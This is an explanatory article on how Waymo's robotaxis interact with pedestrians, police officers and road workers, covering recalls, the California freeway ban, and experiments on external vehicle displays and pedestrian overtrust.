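Waymo has changed how its cars move on public streets. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) described how polite the cars used to be. If a Waymo reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would wait. One regular passenger said her Waymo was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Until recently, she had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough.

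However, Geoffrey Fowler complained in December 2024, a year before Bindley's article, that Waymos kept driving past him at a marked crosswalk. According to Ionescu, Waymo told Fowler that its software is designed to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler replied that the company was putting its prediction of his behaviour above a law meant to protect him.

Fowler's description suggests how such a prediction could go wrong. He would step onto the crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. He waited because he was unsure of the car, but software might classify a person who stops and looks as someone who has decided not to cross. Pedestrians at the zebra crossing in Munich hesitated too. A car that treats hesitation as permission to go will tend to drive past the most careful people. Waymo has not said how much weight its software gives to hesitation, so this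 is only a possible explanation.

By December 2025, Waymo was defending a firmer driving style. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise. He said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

A robotaxi that waits behind a parked lorry also delays everybody behind the robotaxi. Ludwick pointed out that two traffic rules conflict here, since drivers should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A human driver would normally cross the line and go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Millard-Ball's argument about cars that always yield supports Ludwick's, as does the simulator experiment, in which drivers did not always know how to respond to a car that gave way every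 time.

The objection to the new behaviour is that some of it breaks the law or puts pressure on other people. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn beneath a sign that prohibited it, and an apologetic Waymo operator spoke to them through a speaker. Another Waymo changed lanes without signalling. A San Francisco resident recounted a friend's story of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, although Waymo says its cars should always come to a full stop.

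Bindley also reports that a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This closely resembles the piggybacking that Nissan's researchers filmed, which other drivers accepted because it delayed nobody. A Waymo's behavior toward Marc Schreiber is harder to excuse. The car started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front end on a crosswalk. He was surprised, and guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming.

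These are a few people's accounts, and nobody has published counts of such incidents from before and after the change. Injury figures are more systematic, and there is no sign in them that assertiveness has hurt many people. Waymo's chief safety officer said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is a reduction of about 92%, almost the same as the company's figure for all its driving up to June 2026. The cars' total distance had more than doubled by then, so a sharp rise in pedestrian injuries would have shown up in the average.

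But injury figures leave out Schreiber, who was only startled. "Assertive" seems to cover two kinds of driving that Waymo could separate. It would be reasonable for Waymo to still let its cars go round a lorry when the opposite lane is empty, which saves many people time and inconveniences nobody, but to stop them accelerating just behind a pedestrian's heels, which saves perhaps a second and can startle the pedestrian.

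Any change in driving style also disrupts what pedestrians have learned to expect. Schreiber was used to strict, cautious cars and had preferred them. Human drivers' habits change slowly, and one driver's bad mood affects only one car, whereas a software update can change how every Waymo in the city behaves. Pedestrians then learn of the change when they encounter one of the cars.

### Following an officer's hand

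Vehicles also have to read people, and the most demanding case is a police officer directing traffic. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their behaviour at intersections where someone was controlling traffic by hand. (A recall of this kind usually means a software update, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage.)

Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles that might not stay stopped after obeying an officer's hand signal, and could enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September, according to a summary of the official notice by the Chinese news outlet 界面, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then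 something briefly obstructed the officer, presumably blocking the car's view.

So the cars could recognise the gesture, but they had trouble acting on it afterwards. A red traffic light is easier to handle because it stays red until the instruction changes. It is also always in the same place and applies to particular lanes, so engineers can record its location and the lanes it controls on a map. An officer raises a palm for a second or two, then turns away to deal with someone else, but the driver still has to wait. The software therefore has to store an instruction that is no longer visible, even though a green light may be indicating the opposite.

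An automated vehicle also has to work out when a traffic officer's instruction to stop ends. If it stops following the instruction too soon, for example because a bus has hidden the officer, it may drive into crossing traffic. If it keeps following the instruction for too long, it could stay at the intersection after the officer has left. A human driver who loses sight of the officer can look for other clues, such as whether the crossing traffic is still moving and whether anyone else in the queue has set off.

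An automated vehicle also has to work out whose gestures to follow. Police officers, road workers and school crossing guards direct traffic, but people at the roadside also wave to friends, hail taxis and play jokes. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a highway where it isn't allowed to go.

Because officers rarely wave cars through red lights, even a low error rate could make most detections false. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer waves the car through one red light in 10,000, and that the software never misses an officer but mistakes a bystander for one at one red light in 1,000. If the car obeyed every apparent wave, then in 10,000 red lights it would follow one real instruction and run about ten lights by mistake. Engineers could require much stronger evidence before the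 car obeys, but then it would sometimes ignore a real officer standing in the road.

Mistakes about gestures to stop are less serious, because stopping for the wrong person usually delays the car by only a few seconds. A car should therefore obey a raised palm readily, but follow a wave through a red light only with good evidence. Waymo's recall concerned the easier task, stopping, and the cars did stop but started again too early.

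American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded back its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, adds that Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This design may have contributed to the early departures.

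Updates have only sometimes fixed such faults. Axios reported that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations had come after the remedy. Waymo finished the hand-signal update on 6 November 2026, two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to know how well the update works.

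### Closed lanes and the California freeway ban

People also communicate through traffic cones, which override the painted lanes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's cars entered construction zones around Phoenix six times in April 2026, including five times on one day, and that seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said it reached 70 mph in the closed lane and that nobody answered when he and his fiancée tried to get help.

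Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the fault. The cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or they could enter one because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition of cones would solve only the first problem.

Freeway rides resumed later in the year, and more incidents followed. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, and a video of the incident spread widely online.

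Hogan explains that a traffic break is a rolling road block. A patrol car joins the freeway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that a crew further ahead can clear debris or deal with a crash. There is no sign or gesture, so the officer conveys the instruction entirely through the car's movement. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first met one after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

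Driving software usually responds to a slow vehicle by looking for a clear lane and overtaking. A weaving patrol car opens a clear lane every time it crosses to the other side, so a system that treats it as ordinary slow traffic will keep finding chances to pass. This may be what happened on Interstate 280, though Waymo has not published an explanation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo car briefly used the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

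On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" by repeatedly entering construction zones where people were working. The department also cited the traffic break, but the hazard it described was to road workers. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

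*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo had already tried another fix by then, updating its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, adding to eight other incidents since the start of October.

Eleven incidents in six weeks is very few for a company that gives half a million rides a week, even though most of those rides probably don't use a freeway. Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake. But the Waymos tended to do it in groups, with seven cars on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so if one Waymo misreads a crew's cones, several may soon drive into the roadworks.

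At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane fault was still to keep its passenger service off freeways. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has not set a date for a decision. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can hold back when a patrol car starts to weave.

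## External displays and their effect on trust

Pedestrians can infer little from a stopped car, so designers hope to give them more information through external displays. These are lights, text, symbols, projections or sounds that a vehicle directs at people outside it. Researchers call them external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs).

Human drivers seldom gesture on ordinary roads, so an external display that only replaced their gestures would rarely be needed. Companies nevertheless often present displays as such a replacement. In a post about cyclists, Waymo (2021) pointed out that its cars, unlike human drivers, can't nod, wave or make eye contact.

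Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained why the company uses roof lights to communicate with pedestrians in a May 2025 talk, published by the Institute of Design as *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). He said that Waymo's cars mostly signal their intentions by moving, for example by nudging forward at a four-way stop when they are about to take their turn. But pedestrians in San Francisco told Waymo they were unsure when a car had stopped or was coming to a stop, because they didn't know whether it had seen them or whether they should cross. A stopped car cannot signal by moving, so Waymo used the roof lights.

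The idea is older than the robotaxi service. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, describes a car that detects someone about to cross, decides how to respond, and announces its decision with a sign, lights or a loudspeaker.

### Forms, positions and messages

Companies have tried very different designs. According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford's test cars had a screen above the windscreen that blinked in various ways, while the startup Drive.ai put English text on the sides of its vans in Dallas. The industry had not agreed on a common standard for these signals, or even that cars would need them.

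Text on an external display is precise, but only people who can read that language from across the road will understand it. A light band, a strip of LEDs that pulses or changes colour, doesn't depend on language, but people have to learn what it means. Symbols can be familiar and still ambiguous, since a walking figure might mean "you may walk" or "someone is walking here".

Projections put the message on the road instead of on the vehicle. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, note that several people can see a projection at once from different angles, and that people already look to the road surface for traffic information. However, bright daylight, bad weather and uneven paving make projections harder to see.

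Sound is the only one of these forms that reaches a blind pedestrian. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other signals. But other people nearby would also hear the speech and might not know whom the car was addressing.

Choosing a colour for an external display is difficult because traffic already uses most of the conspicuous ones. Many researchers have settled on cyan, which has no established meaning on the road. Some participants in Colley and colleagues' study found cyan hard to see on a white car and suggested amber or red instead. Colley and colleagues rejected both because amber already means that a car is turning, and red means that it is braking or that others must stop.

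Yue and colleagues cite a review in which 97% of display designs showed whether the vehicle would yield. They argue that this suits an ordinary crossing but is not detailed enough for a shared space, where pedestrians may want to know on which side the vehicle will pass them.

### Why "stopping" is safer than "walk"

A display can describe what the vehicle is doing or give people instructions. The title of MIT Technology Review's *New Self-Driving Car Tells Pedestrians When It's Safe to Cross the Street* suggests that Drive.ai planned displays that give instructions.

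A display that advises pedestrians to cross can be unsafe because the car controls only its own movement. If the car stops in the near lane of a two-lane road while human drivers keep going in the far lane, as they did in the pedestrian part of Colley and colleagues' experiment, a display reading "Stopping" would be accurate, but one reading "Walk" could send someone into moving traffic.

Several people may also see the same display. A message that it is safe to cross might be correct for an adult at the kerb, but a child further along the pavement might think it is meant for her. A message that only describes the car would be equally true for both.

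Pedestrians can also check a display that describes what the car is doing. If it reads "stopping", they can see whether the car is slowing down, and they still have to decide whether to cross. An instruction such as "walk" gives them less reason to look, which matters most when the software has made a mistake.

Human drivers also give bad advice when they wave someone across without checking the next lane, so a display that only reports what the car is doing might be better than a wave. But if a light comes on every time a car lets people cross, regular pedestrians will probably come to treat it as a walk signal, whatever its designers intended. Careful wording reduces the risk that pedestrians will take a display as advice, but does not remove it.

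### Trust, perceived safety and cooperation

Researchers often say that displays "improve interaction", which can refer to trust, perceived safety or cooperation. Trust is the belief that one can rely on the vehicle, and researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I trust the system". Perceived safety is how safe people feel during the encounter, which they might rate on a scale from anxious to relaxed. Cooperation is behaviour, including crossing promptly when a vehicle yields and letting it through at other times.

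Trust and cooperation do not always occur together. Some of the people who made way for the shuttle in Sion feared that the technology would fail, so they cooperated without much trust. The Danish children who stepped in front of a shuttle for fun trusted it completely. If Millard-Ball is right, people who are sure that a car will stop have less reason to let it go first, so a display that raises trust could reduce cooperation. Higher trust in an experiment therefore does not establish how people will treat the vehicle.

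### Higher ratings in virtual reality

Yue and colleagues tested a display that projects a vehicle's path onto the ground in cyan, up to three seconds ahead, or about 8 metres at the vehicles' top speed of 10 km/h. They wanted pedestrians to see where a vehicle was going and decide whether to give way, instead of having the vehicle always yield.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 34 wore headsets to walk around a virtual copy of a shared space on the University of Sydney's campus. Each spent about three minutes in each of three conditions: several vehicles without projections, several vehicles with projections, and a single vehicle with a projection. They then filled in questionnaires on trust, perceived safety, workload and the quality of the experience.

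With several vehicles present, the projections improved people's ratings on every measure, and the differences in trust and perceived safety were very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the projections, eight people said they could not tell whether a vehicle would yield, and a vehicle that stopped to give way could look broken down.

The projections worked less well when several vehicles changed speed or direction at once. Seven people struggled to tell when a vehicle was slowing or stopping, and nine said they trusted the vehicles less during these changes because they could not interpret the paths quickly enough. People found a single vehicle with a projection less demanding than several, but trust and perceived safety did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

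The study did not test a single vehicle without a projection, so it cannot show how much the display helps when a person meets only one vehicle. Also, 16 of the 18 participants were women. In Ashford, far more women than men reported anxiety about sharing a square with traffic, so a more balanced group might have started with higher ratings and gained less from the display.

Eight participants thought the projected paths invaded their space, because they believed pedestrians should have priority there. Six thought that neither side had priority, and some enjoyed letting a vehicle through as an act of generosity. A bright path across the paving shows where the vehicle plans to go, but it also marks the next few metres of ground as the vehicle's, much as a car does by creeping forward. People who think the ground is theirs will naturally resent this.

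Colley and colleagues tested a simpler display on more kinds of road user. Their 40 participants were aged 21 to 30 and mostly students. Each took part as a pedestrian, a driver with a steering wheel and pedals, and a cyclist on a stationary bicycle with a fan to simulate wind. In half of the 18 short scenarios, the automated vehicles had a cyan light band around all four sides that blinked when they yielded. The researchers also varied whether other people were standing nearby or crossing the participant's path.

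| Average result | Without the light band | With the light band |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the vehicle (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the intersection | 15.05 seconds | 13.79 seconds |
| Cyclists' time before entering the intersection | 18.84 seconds | 20.24 seconds |

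The band improved ratings substantially, and by similar amounts in all three groups. Cyclists gave the lowest trust ratings, averaging 3.21 compared with 3.29 for drivers and 3.53 for pedestrians, although the difference between cyclists and drivers was too small to be reliable. In the cyclists' scenario, automated vehicles turned right across their path, which is frightening for anyone on a bicycle. The simulated bicycle also braked slowly, which probably made the cyclists more nervous than they would have been on a real one.

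The researchers write that they left the light band unexplained to test whether people understood it intuitively. But before every scenario with a display, participants read that the band would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The experiment therefore tested a signal participants had just learned about. Before the other scenarios, they read that the vehicles would not communicate through a display, which may have encouraged lower ratings.

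The relevant vehicle in each scenario also yielded every time, so participants who trusted the light were always right. The experiment therefore could not show whether a display helps people tell a car that will stop from one that won't, which is the judgement that keeps them safe on a real street.

### What people did

The light band had much less effect on behaviour than on ratings. Drivers entered the intersection about 1.3 seconds sooner with it, while cyclists waited about 1.4 seconds longer. It did not significantly change how long pedestrians waited, or the total time pedestrians and cyclists took.

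The drivers' result is the most encouraging because the researchers set up the intersection as a deadlock. Under German rules, the participant had to wait for a car on the right, which had to wait for the automated vehicle opposite, which had to wait for the participant. Someone had to give way before anyone could move, so it was useful for one vehicle to signal that it was doing so. Lee and colleagues had suggested that human gestures matter most in this situation, when everyone has stopped.

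Cyclists may have waited longer because the display gave them something extra to check before they set off. In two of the three versions of their scenario, they looked at automated vehicles more when the vehicles had light bands. A second and a half is not long to spend looking carefully at a vehicle turning across one's path, but the wait does not improve traffic flow.

The far lane probably explains why the displays did not shorten pedestrians' crossing times. Drivers there never stopped, so even a participant who trusted the automated vehicle completely had to wait for a gap in that lane. The experiment's design may therefore have hidden a benefit that would appear on a one-way street. Colley and colleagues cite earlier studies in which displays did shorten crossing times.

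The timing of the signal was another problem. The band seems to have started blinking only once the vehicle had stopped, and some participants complained that this was too late to help. One thought that vehicles with the display showed their intentions later than those without it, perhaps because this participant was waiting for the light instead of watching the car slow down. Colley and colleagues recommend signalling earlier, when the vehicle is three to five seconds away, which is 33 to 56 metres at 40 km/h. A light is harder to see at that distance, and the software has to settle on an action before it is clear what other road users will do.

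### Displays that suit the place

In a shared space, a display is also part of the surroundings for people who are not trying to cross. Wang and colleagues therefore designed displays for a pedestrian street in Sydney that passenger pods occasionally use, and asked whether the displays could make encounters there pleasant as well as clear.

The 25 participants watched a pod approach at 2 metres per second and stop about 2 metres in front of them. In the plainest version, the pod had only a pulsing cyan light band on the front. The other three versions each added a second display. In "glow", the pod's whole body pulsed blue. In "wave", glowing ripples spread and shrank on the ground around it. In "step", the paving tiles lit up as it rolled over them. The researchers had told participants three times beforehand that the light band meant the pod would stop and give way.

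Participants liked "step" best, and 12 ranked it first. Some compared it to a dance floor or a video game, and it reminded eight of the city's light festival. Six thought it made the pod seem to belong there.

People felt less safe with "Glow" than with the plain light band, and eight of the 25 took it as a request to move, although they had learned that the light band meant the opposite. Several associated the flashing with emergency vehicles. The researchers had first made the body cyan, but changed it to blue after a small pilot so that people could still see the cyan band. The change may have made the pod look more like a police car.

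People also read more into the displays than the designers intended. The tiles in "step" lit up only as the pod passed over them, but some participants thought they showed the pod's planned path.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an attractive display is likely to make people feel safer, because participants who found a display attractive also tended to feel safe. But feeling safe may instead make people more inclined to like the display. "Wave" and "step" were the more popular designs, yet neither scored significantly higher than the plain band for perceived safety. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that carefully chosen effects can make a pod more enjoyable without making people feel less safe. It does not show whether people would still enjoy the display after encountering the pod every day for a year.

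None of the three experiments measured everything, and the biggest gap is in behaviour.

| Display tested | Trust | Perceived safety | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected paths | Measured | Measured | Described only in interviews |
| Light band for three groups | Measured | Measured | Waiting time, total time and gaze |
| Displays for a Sydney street | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |

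The waiting times measure how quickly people accept an offer to go first, but not whether they ever let the vehicle go first, which is also part of cooperation.

### Whether movement is enough

Sceptics can point out that most people manage without displays. Colley and colleagues accept that road users rely mainly on how a vehicle moves and usually interpret it correctly. In an earlier test on real streets at Stanford, Rothenbücher and colleagues used a car with a hidden driver and no external display, and pedestrians generally had little difficulty with it. The test did not compare this car with one that had a display, so it cannot show that a display would have been useless, but it suggests that a seemingly empty driver's seat is not in itself a serious obstacle to crossing.

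The behavioural results also partly support the sceptics. If a display makes pedestrians feel much better but they cross no sooner, it may only confirm what they had already seen. Braking early would give them the same information without a new signal to learn, and every company's cars could do it.

Google anticipated this objection in its patent, arguing that merely stopping "may not be sufficiently reassuring to the pedestrian", as quoted by TIME. For example, when a robotaxi stops with a delivery van ahead of it, better braking cannot fully show whether the car is yielding or blocked, but a light that comes on only when the car is yielding could.

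Feeling safer also has some value of its own. Elwick Square in Ashford worked badly for the people who took long detours round it, even though cars were not hitting them. A display that lets pedestrians stop worrying about a vehicle would improve their walk even if they arrived no sooner, as long as their confidence was justified.

Sceptics seem to be right that external displays add little in most encounters, though defenders seem to be right that they help in standoffs. A display is most likely to be useful when a vehicle has already stopped and people cannot tell why. It is much less useful on a car that brakes clearly and early, and it cannot compensate for late braking.

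### Waymo's roof dome

Waymo's Jaguars have a ring of LEDs on the dome that houses their main laser sensor. Powell said the ring is visible from every direction, in sunlight and at night. Waymo first used it to help passengers find the right car, for example when several were waiting outside a shopping mall near Phoenix.

In 2023, Waymo announced two visual messages for other people on the street. According to Maruccia, in *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*, moving grey and white rectangles meant that the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and a yellow figure meant that someone was crossing. The second was presumably for drivers behind, who might not be able to see why the car had stopped. Both messages describe the situation rather than telling anyone to walk. However, a pedestrian might well mistake the yellow figure for a crossing signal, and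 nothing about the rectangles obviously suggests yielding.

Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024), published in November, described "easy-to-interpret iconography" on the car's dome that showed pedestrians the car was yielding to them. Waymo's guide for emergency services (2024), published the following month, listed a pedestrian icon among the images the dome could show, along with the company's logo and the passenger's initials.

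It is less clear whether the cars still display the yielding message. Waymo's current page for London mentions only initials and an image of a person getting in or out. *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* (Theresa, 2026), published on 5 December, also describes the lights only as a way for passengers to identify their car. Both sources describe features for passengers, so neither rules out the yielding message. Waymo does not appear to have announced that it has dropped the message, but there is no public confirmation from 2026 that it is still in use.

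The image of a person getting out has a clearer purpose. A passenger who opens a door into a cyclist's path can cause serious injury, and the cyclist cannot predict this from the way the car drives. Warning of it is therefore one of the strongest uses for an external display. Waymo (2023) described using the dome to show what the passenger was about to do, and the company has since said that cyclists get a visual cue when a door might soon open.

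The robotaxi company Zoox has fitted its vehicles with external loudspeakers and microphones through which emergency responders can talk to its staff, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025). This restores a little of what the attendants in Sion provided, but talking to a remote employee takes far too long to decide who crosses first.

Differences between companies' signals matter because people have to learn what the signals mean. One of Colley and colleagues' participants said that all automated vehicles should use the same signals because learning them would otherwise be too hard. According to Maruccia, Waymo supports common standards but also wants to lead in developing them. Without common standards, a pedestrian in a city with several robotaxi companies may need to remember what each company's lights mean, and will probably find it easier to watch the wheels.

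## When a vehicle's signals mislead or distract

Watching the wheels is a good habit, but a display that is nearly always right gives people less reason to keep it up. Overtrust means relying on a vehicle or its signals more than their reliability justifies, and it can develop gradually. At first, a pedestrian sees a robotaxi's light come on, watches the car slow down, and then crosses. After dozens of correct signals, she starts walking as soon as the light comes on. One day the light comes on and the car keeps going, because the software has made a mistake or because the car is stopping for someone further along the street.

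A pedestrian may never learn from experience to check whether a robotaxi's signal light is right. If, for example, the light were wrong once in 10,000 times and she crossed in front of ten robotaxis a day, she would encounter a wrong signal about once every three years. Checking would seem pointless long before then. But in a city with 100,000 such crossings a day, about ten people would encounter a wrong signal every day. A more reliable light would mislead fewer people, but they would be less prepared when it did.

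### Laboratory tests of wrong signals

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this sequence in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Sixty people walked around a room with a virtual street projected onto it, and each encountered an automated car 50 times. The car came round a corner at 48 km/h. The researchers told participants that a pulsing white light band meant the car was yielding, and that without the light it might or might not stop.

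After each person had seen 18 correct signals, the light band came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down. Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. The car reached them less than three seconds after the light came on, about the time it takes to walk across a single lane.

These 53 people had been on the road in only four of their 636 earlier encounters with a car that showed no light and did not stop. That number is low partly because the researchers had excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked out in front of such cars. Even so, the light clearly led people to step into the road.

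For about half the participants, the light normally came on one second before the car braked, and for the rest, one second after. The two groups did equally badly at the first false signal. At another false signal 13 encounters later, five of the 25 people who were used to the late light were on the road, but none of the 28 who were used to the early light. The researchers suggest that people learned from the first false signal to check whether the car was braking, and that the early light gave them time to do so.

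The experiment does not establish that long experience made people careless. Everyone had seen 18 correct signals before the first false one, and no comparison group saw a false one at the start. Some participants might have walked out in response to a false signal even on their first crossing, because the researchers had told them what the light meant. However, people did enter the road earlier as the experiment went on, which fits the idea that they were checking less.

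*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 people aged 23–38 with 17 aged 65–77. Participants watched videos of a car approaching through a car park and imagined crossing an empty parking space. A steady cyan light meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield.

Average trust in the display rose from 4.75 to 5.32 on a seven-point scale after 18 correct signals. It then fell to 4.04, still about the middle of the scale, after another 18 signals, six of which were wrong. Older people trusted the display more overall (5.17, compared with 4.29 for younger people), and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the errors.

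This could be dangerous, because older pedestrians are more likely to suffer severe injuries when hit by a car. But the participants were sitting at a screen, and the false yielding signals were harmless because the car drove past without crossing the participant's intended path. The study shows that older people thought better of the display, but not that they would step in front of a moving car because of it. Both experiments are also several years old, and few participants can have had much experience of driverless cars.

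### One message, several readers

A display can be accurate and still mislead someone. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h when it detects a woman 40 metres ahead, waiting to cross. It starts braking evenly to stop just short of her and turns on a light band that means it is yielding.

A man is also waiting to cross, only 15 metres ahead of the car. He sees the light come on and the car begin to slow, and both suggest that it is stopping for him. But it will pass him a second and a half later at about 32 km/h. If he steps out half a second after the light comes on, the car will be less than 10 metres away and would need about 13 metres to stop, allowing half a second to react.

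Other people can misread the same light:

- The woman may think it covers the whole road and walk into the far lane, where human drivers are not stopping.
- A cyclist riding up between the robotaxi and the kerb may think the car is letting her through, and hit the woman as she steps out.
- A driver behind may mistake the light for hazard lights and overtake, unable to see the woman in front of the car.

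Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else. This is good advice but hard to apply, because pedestrians can't tell from a light band whom it is meant for. A line projected onto the road where the car will stop would help the man, but it would have to be visible 40 metres ahead of the car, possibly in bright sunlight.

It would be easier to delay the light until the car has passed everyone it is not stopping for. In this example, the delay would be a second and a half, and the woman would still see the light more than five seconds before the car stopped. On a crowded pavement, though, more than one person might think the light is for them no matter when it comes on.

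### Signals in two lanes

A pedestrian on a wider street may see several displays at once. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Are eHMIs always helpful?*, 2026) studied this with 45 people aged 20–28, mostly postgraduates, who wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Each person crossed a street 18 times, with automated cars in the two lanes ahead travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, only the cars in one lane yielded.

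The cars in each lane showed either nothing, a description of what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). The researchers tested each of the nine combinations twice, switching which lane yielded.

Displays in only one lane helped people decide faster. The average wait was 11.7 seconds with no displays, 8.9 seconds when the near cars showed descriptions, and 7.6 seconds when they showed instructions. With displays in both lanes, people waited longer than with none, between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds on average.

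Displays on cars in the far lane also drew attention away from the near lane, which people had to cross first. When no cars had displays, participants looked at far-lane cars for 17% of the time they spent looking at any car. When only the far-lane cars had displays, this share rose to 27% for displays that gave instructions and 34% for those that gave descriptions.

The most worrying results come from trials where the far cars signalled that they were yielding while the near cars kept going. The researchers counted participants as misled if they looked at the near cars and waited an unusually short time compared with trials where the far cars had no display. The table shows the share of participants misled.

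| Near cars, not yielding | Far cars show "Walk" | Far cars show "Braking" |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 53.3% | 11.1% |
| "Driving" | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| "Stop" | 46.7% | 11.1% |

A "Walk" display on a far car misled more than half the participants when the near cars had no display. Showing "Driving" on the near cars largely prevented this, but showing "Stop" hardly helped. One possible reason is that a pedestrian could also take "Stop" to mean that the car is stopping.

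Descriptions were not always safer, however, because the safest wording for one car depends on what the cars around it show. When the near cars yielded and the far cars did not, "Walk" on the near cars misled 42% of participants and "Braking" misled 16% if the far cars had no display. If the far cars also had displays, "Walk" misled 4% and "Braking" about 30%.

That people were "misled" is inferred from their short looks and short waits, but someone who has spotted a good gap may need only a short look. There is other evidence of danger, though. In Ye and colleagues' statistical model, people misled by the far cars had about five times the odds of leaving the near lane less than 1.5 seconds before a car reached the same spot. That margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with them.

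These results probably overstate the danger on an ordinary street, because the lanes conflicted in every trial. Participants were also young and crossed alone. But they rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, so a company that chose its display from user ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

### Showing a message only when someone seems unsure

A display that appears less often has fewer chances to distract people. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built one that turns on only when the pedestrian and the car both seem to be waiting or both seem to be going.

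The software estimates how much the pedestrian would have to speed up or slow down to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the car. If she is d metres from that point, walking at v metres per second, and the car will arrive in T seconds, the acceleration she needs is 2(d − vT)/T². Suppose she is 3 metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second. If the car is 4 seconds away, she needs an acceleration of about −0.3 metres per second squared. She would have to slow down to arrive with the car, so she will probably go first. If the car is 1.5 seconds away, she needs +0.8. She would have to speed up, so she will probably wait.

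The researchers used 275 encounters filmed by drones at German intersections to find where people switch from waiting to going. The software makes a similar estimate for the car, then gives the pedestrian and the car each a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly they seem inclined to go first. It combines the two values, s<sub>p</sub> and s<sub>v</sub>, into a cooperation score:

score = s<sub>v</sub>(1 − s<sub>p</sub>) + s<sub>p</sub>(1 − s<sub>v</sub>)

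The display comes on when the score is below 0.9. If the pedestrian is at 0.98 and the car at 0.05, both values indicate that she will go first. The score is 0.93, so the display stays off. If both are at 0.1, they are both hesitating. The score is only 0.18, so the display comes on.

The researchers tested the system on 32 people in virtual reality, with an automated car in the near lane and a human-driven car in the far lane. They compared the system with no display and with a fixed display that always came on when the car was 25 metres away. Both displays read "WALK" or "DON'T WALK".

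| Average result | No display | Fixed display | Selective display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of encounter, car yielding | 10.1 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Attention to surroundings, car yielding (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
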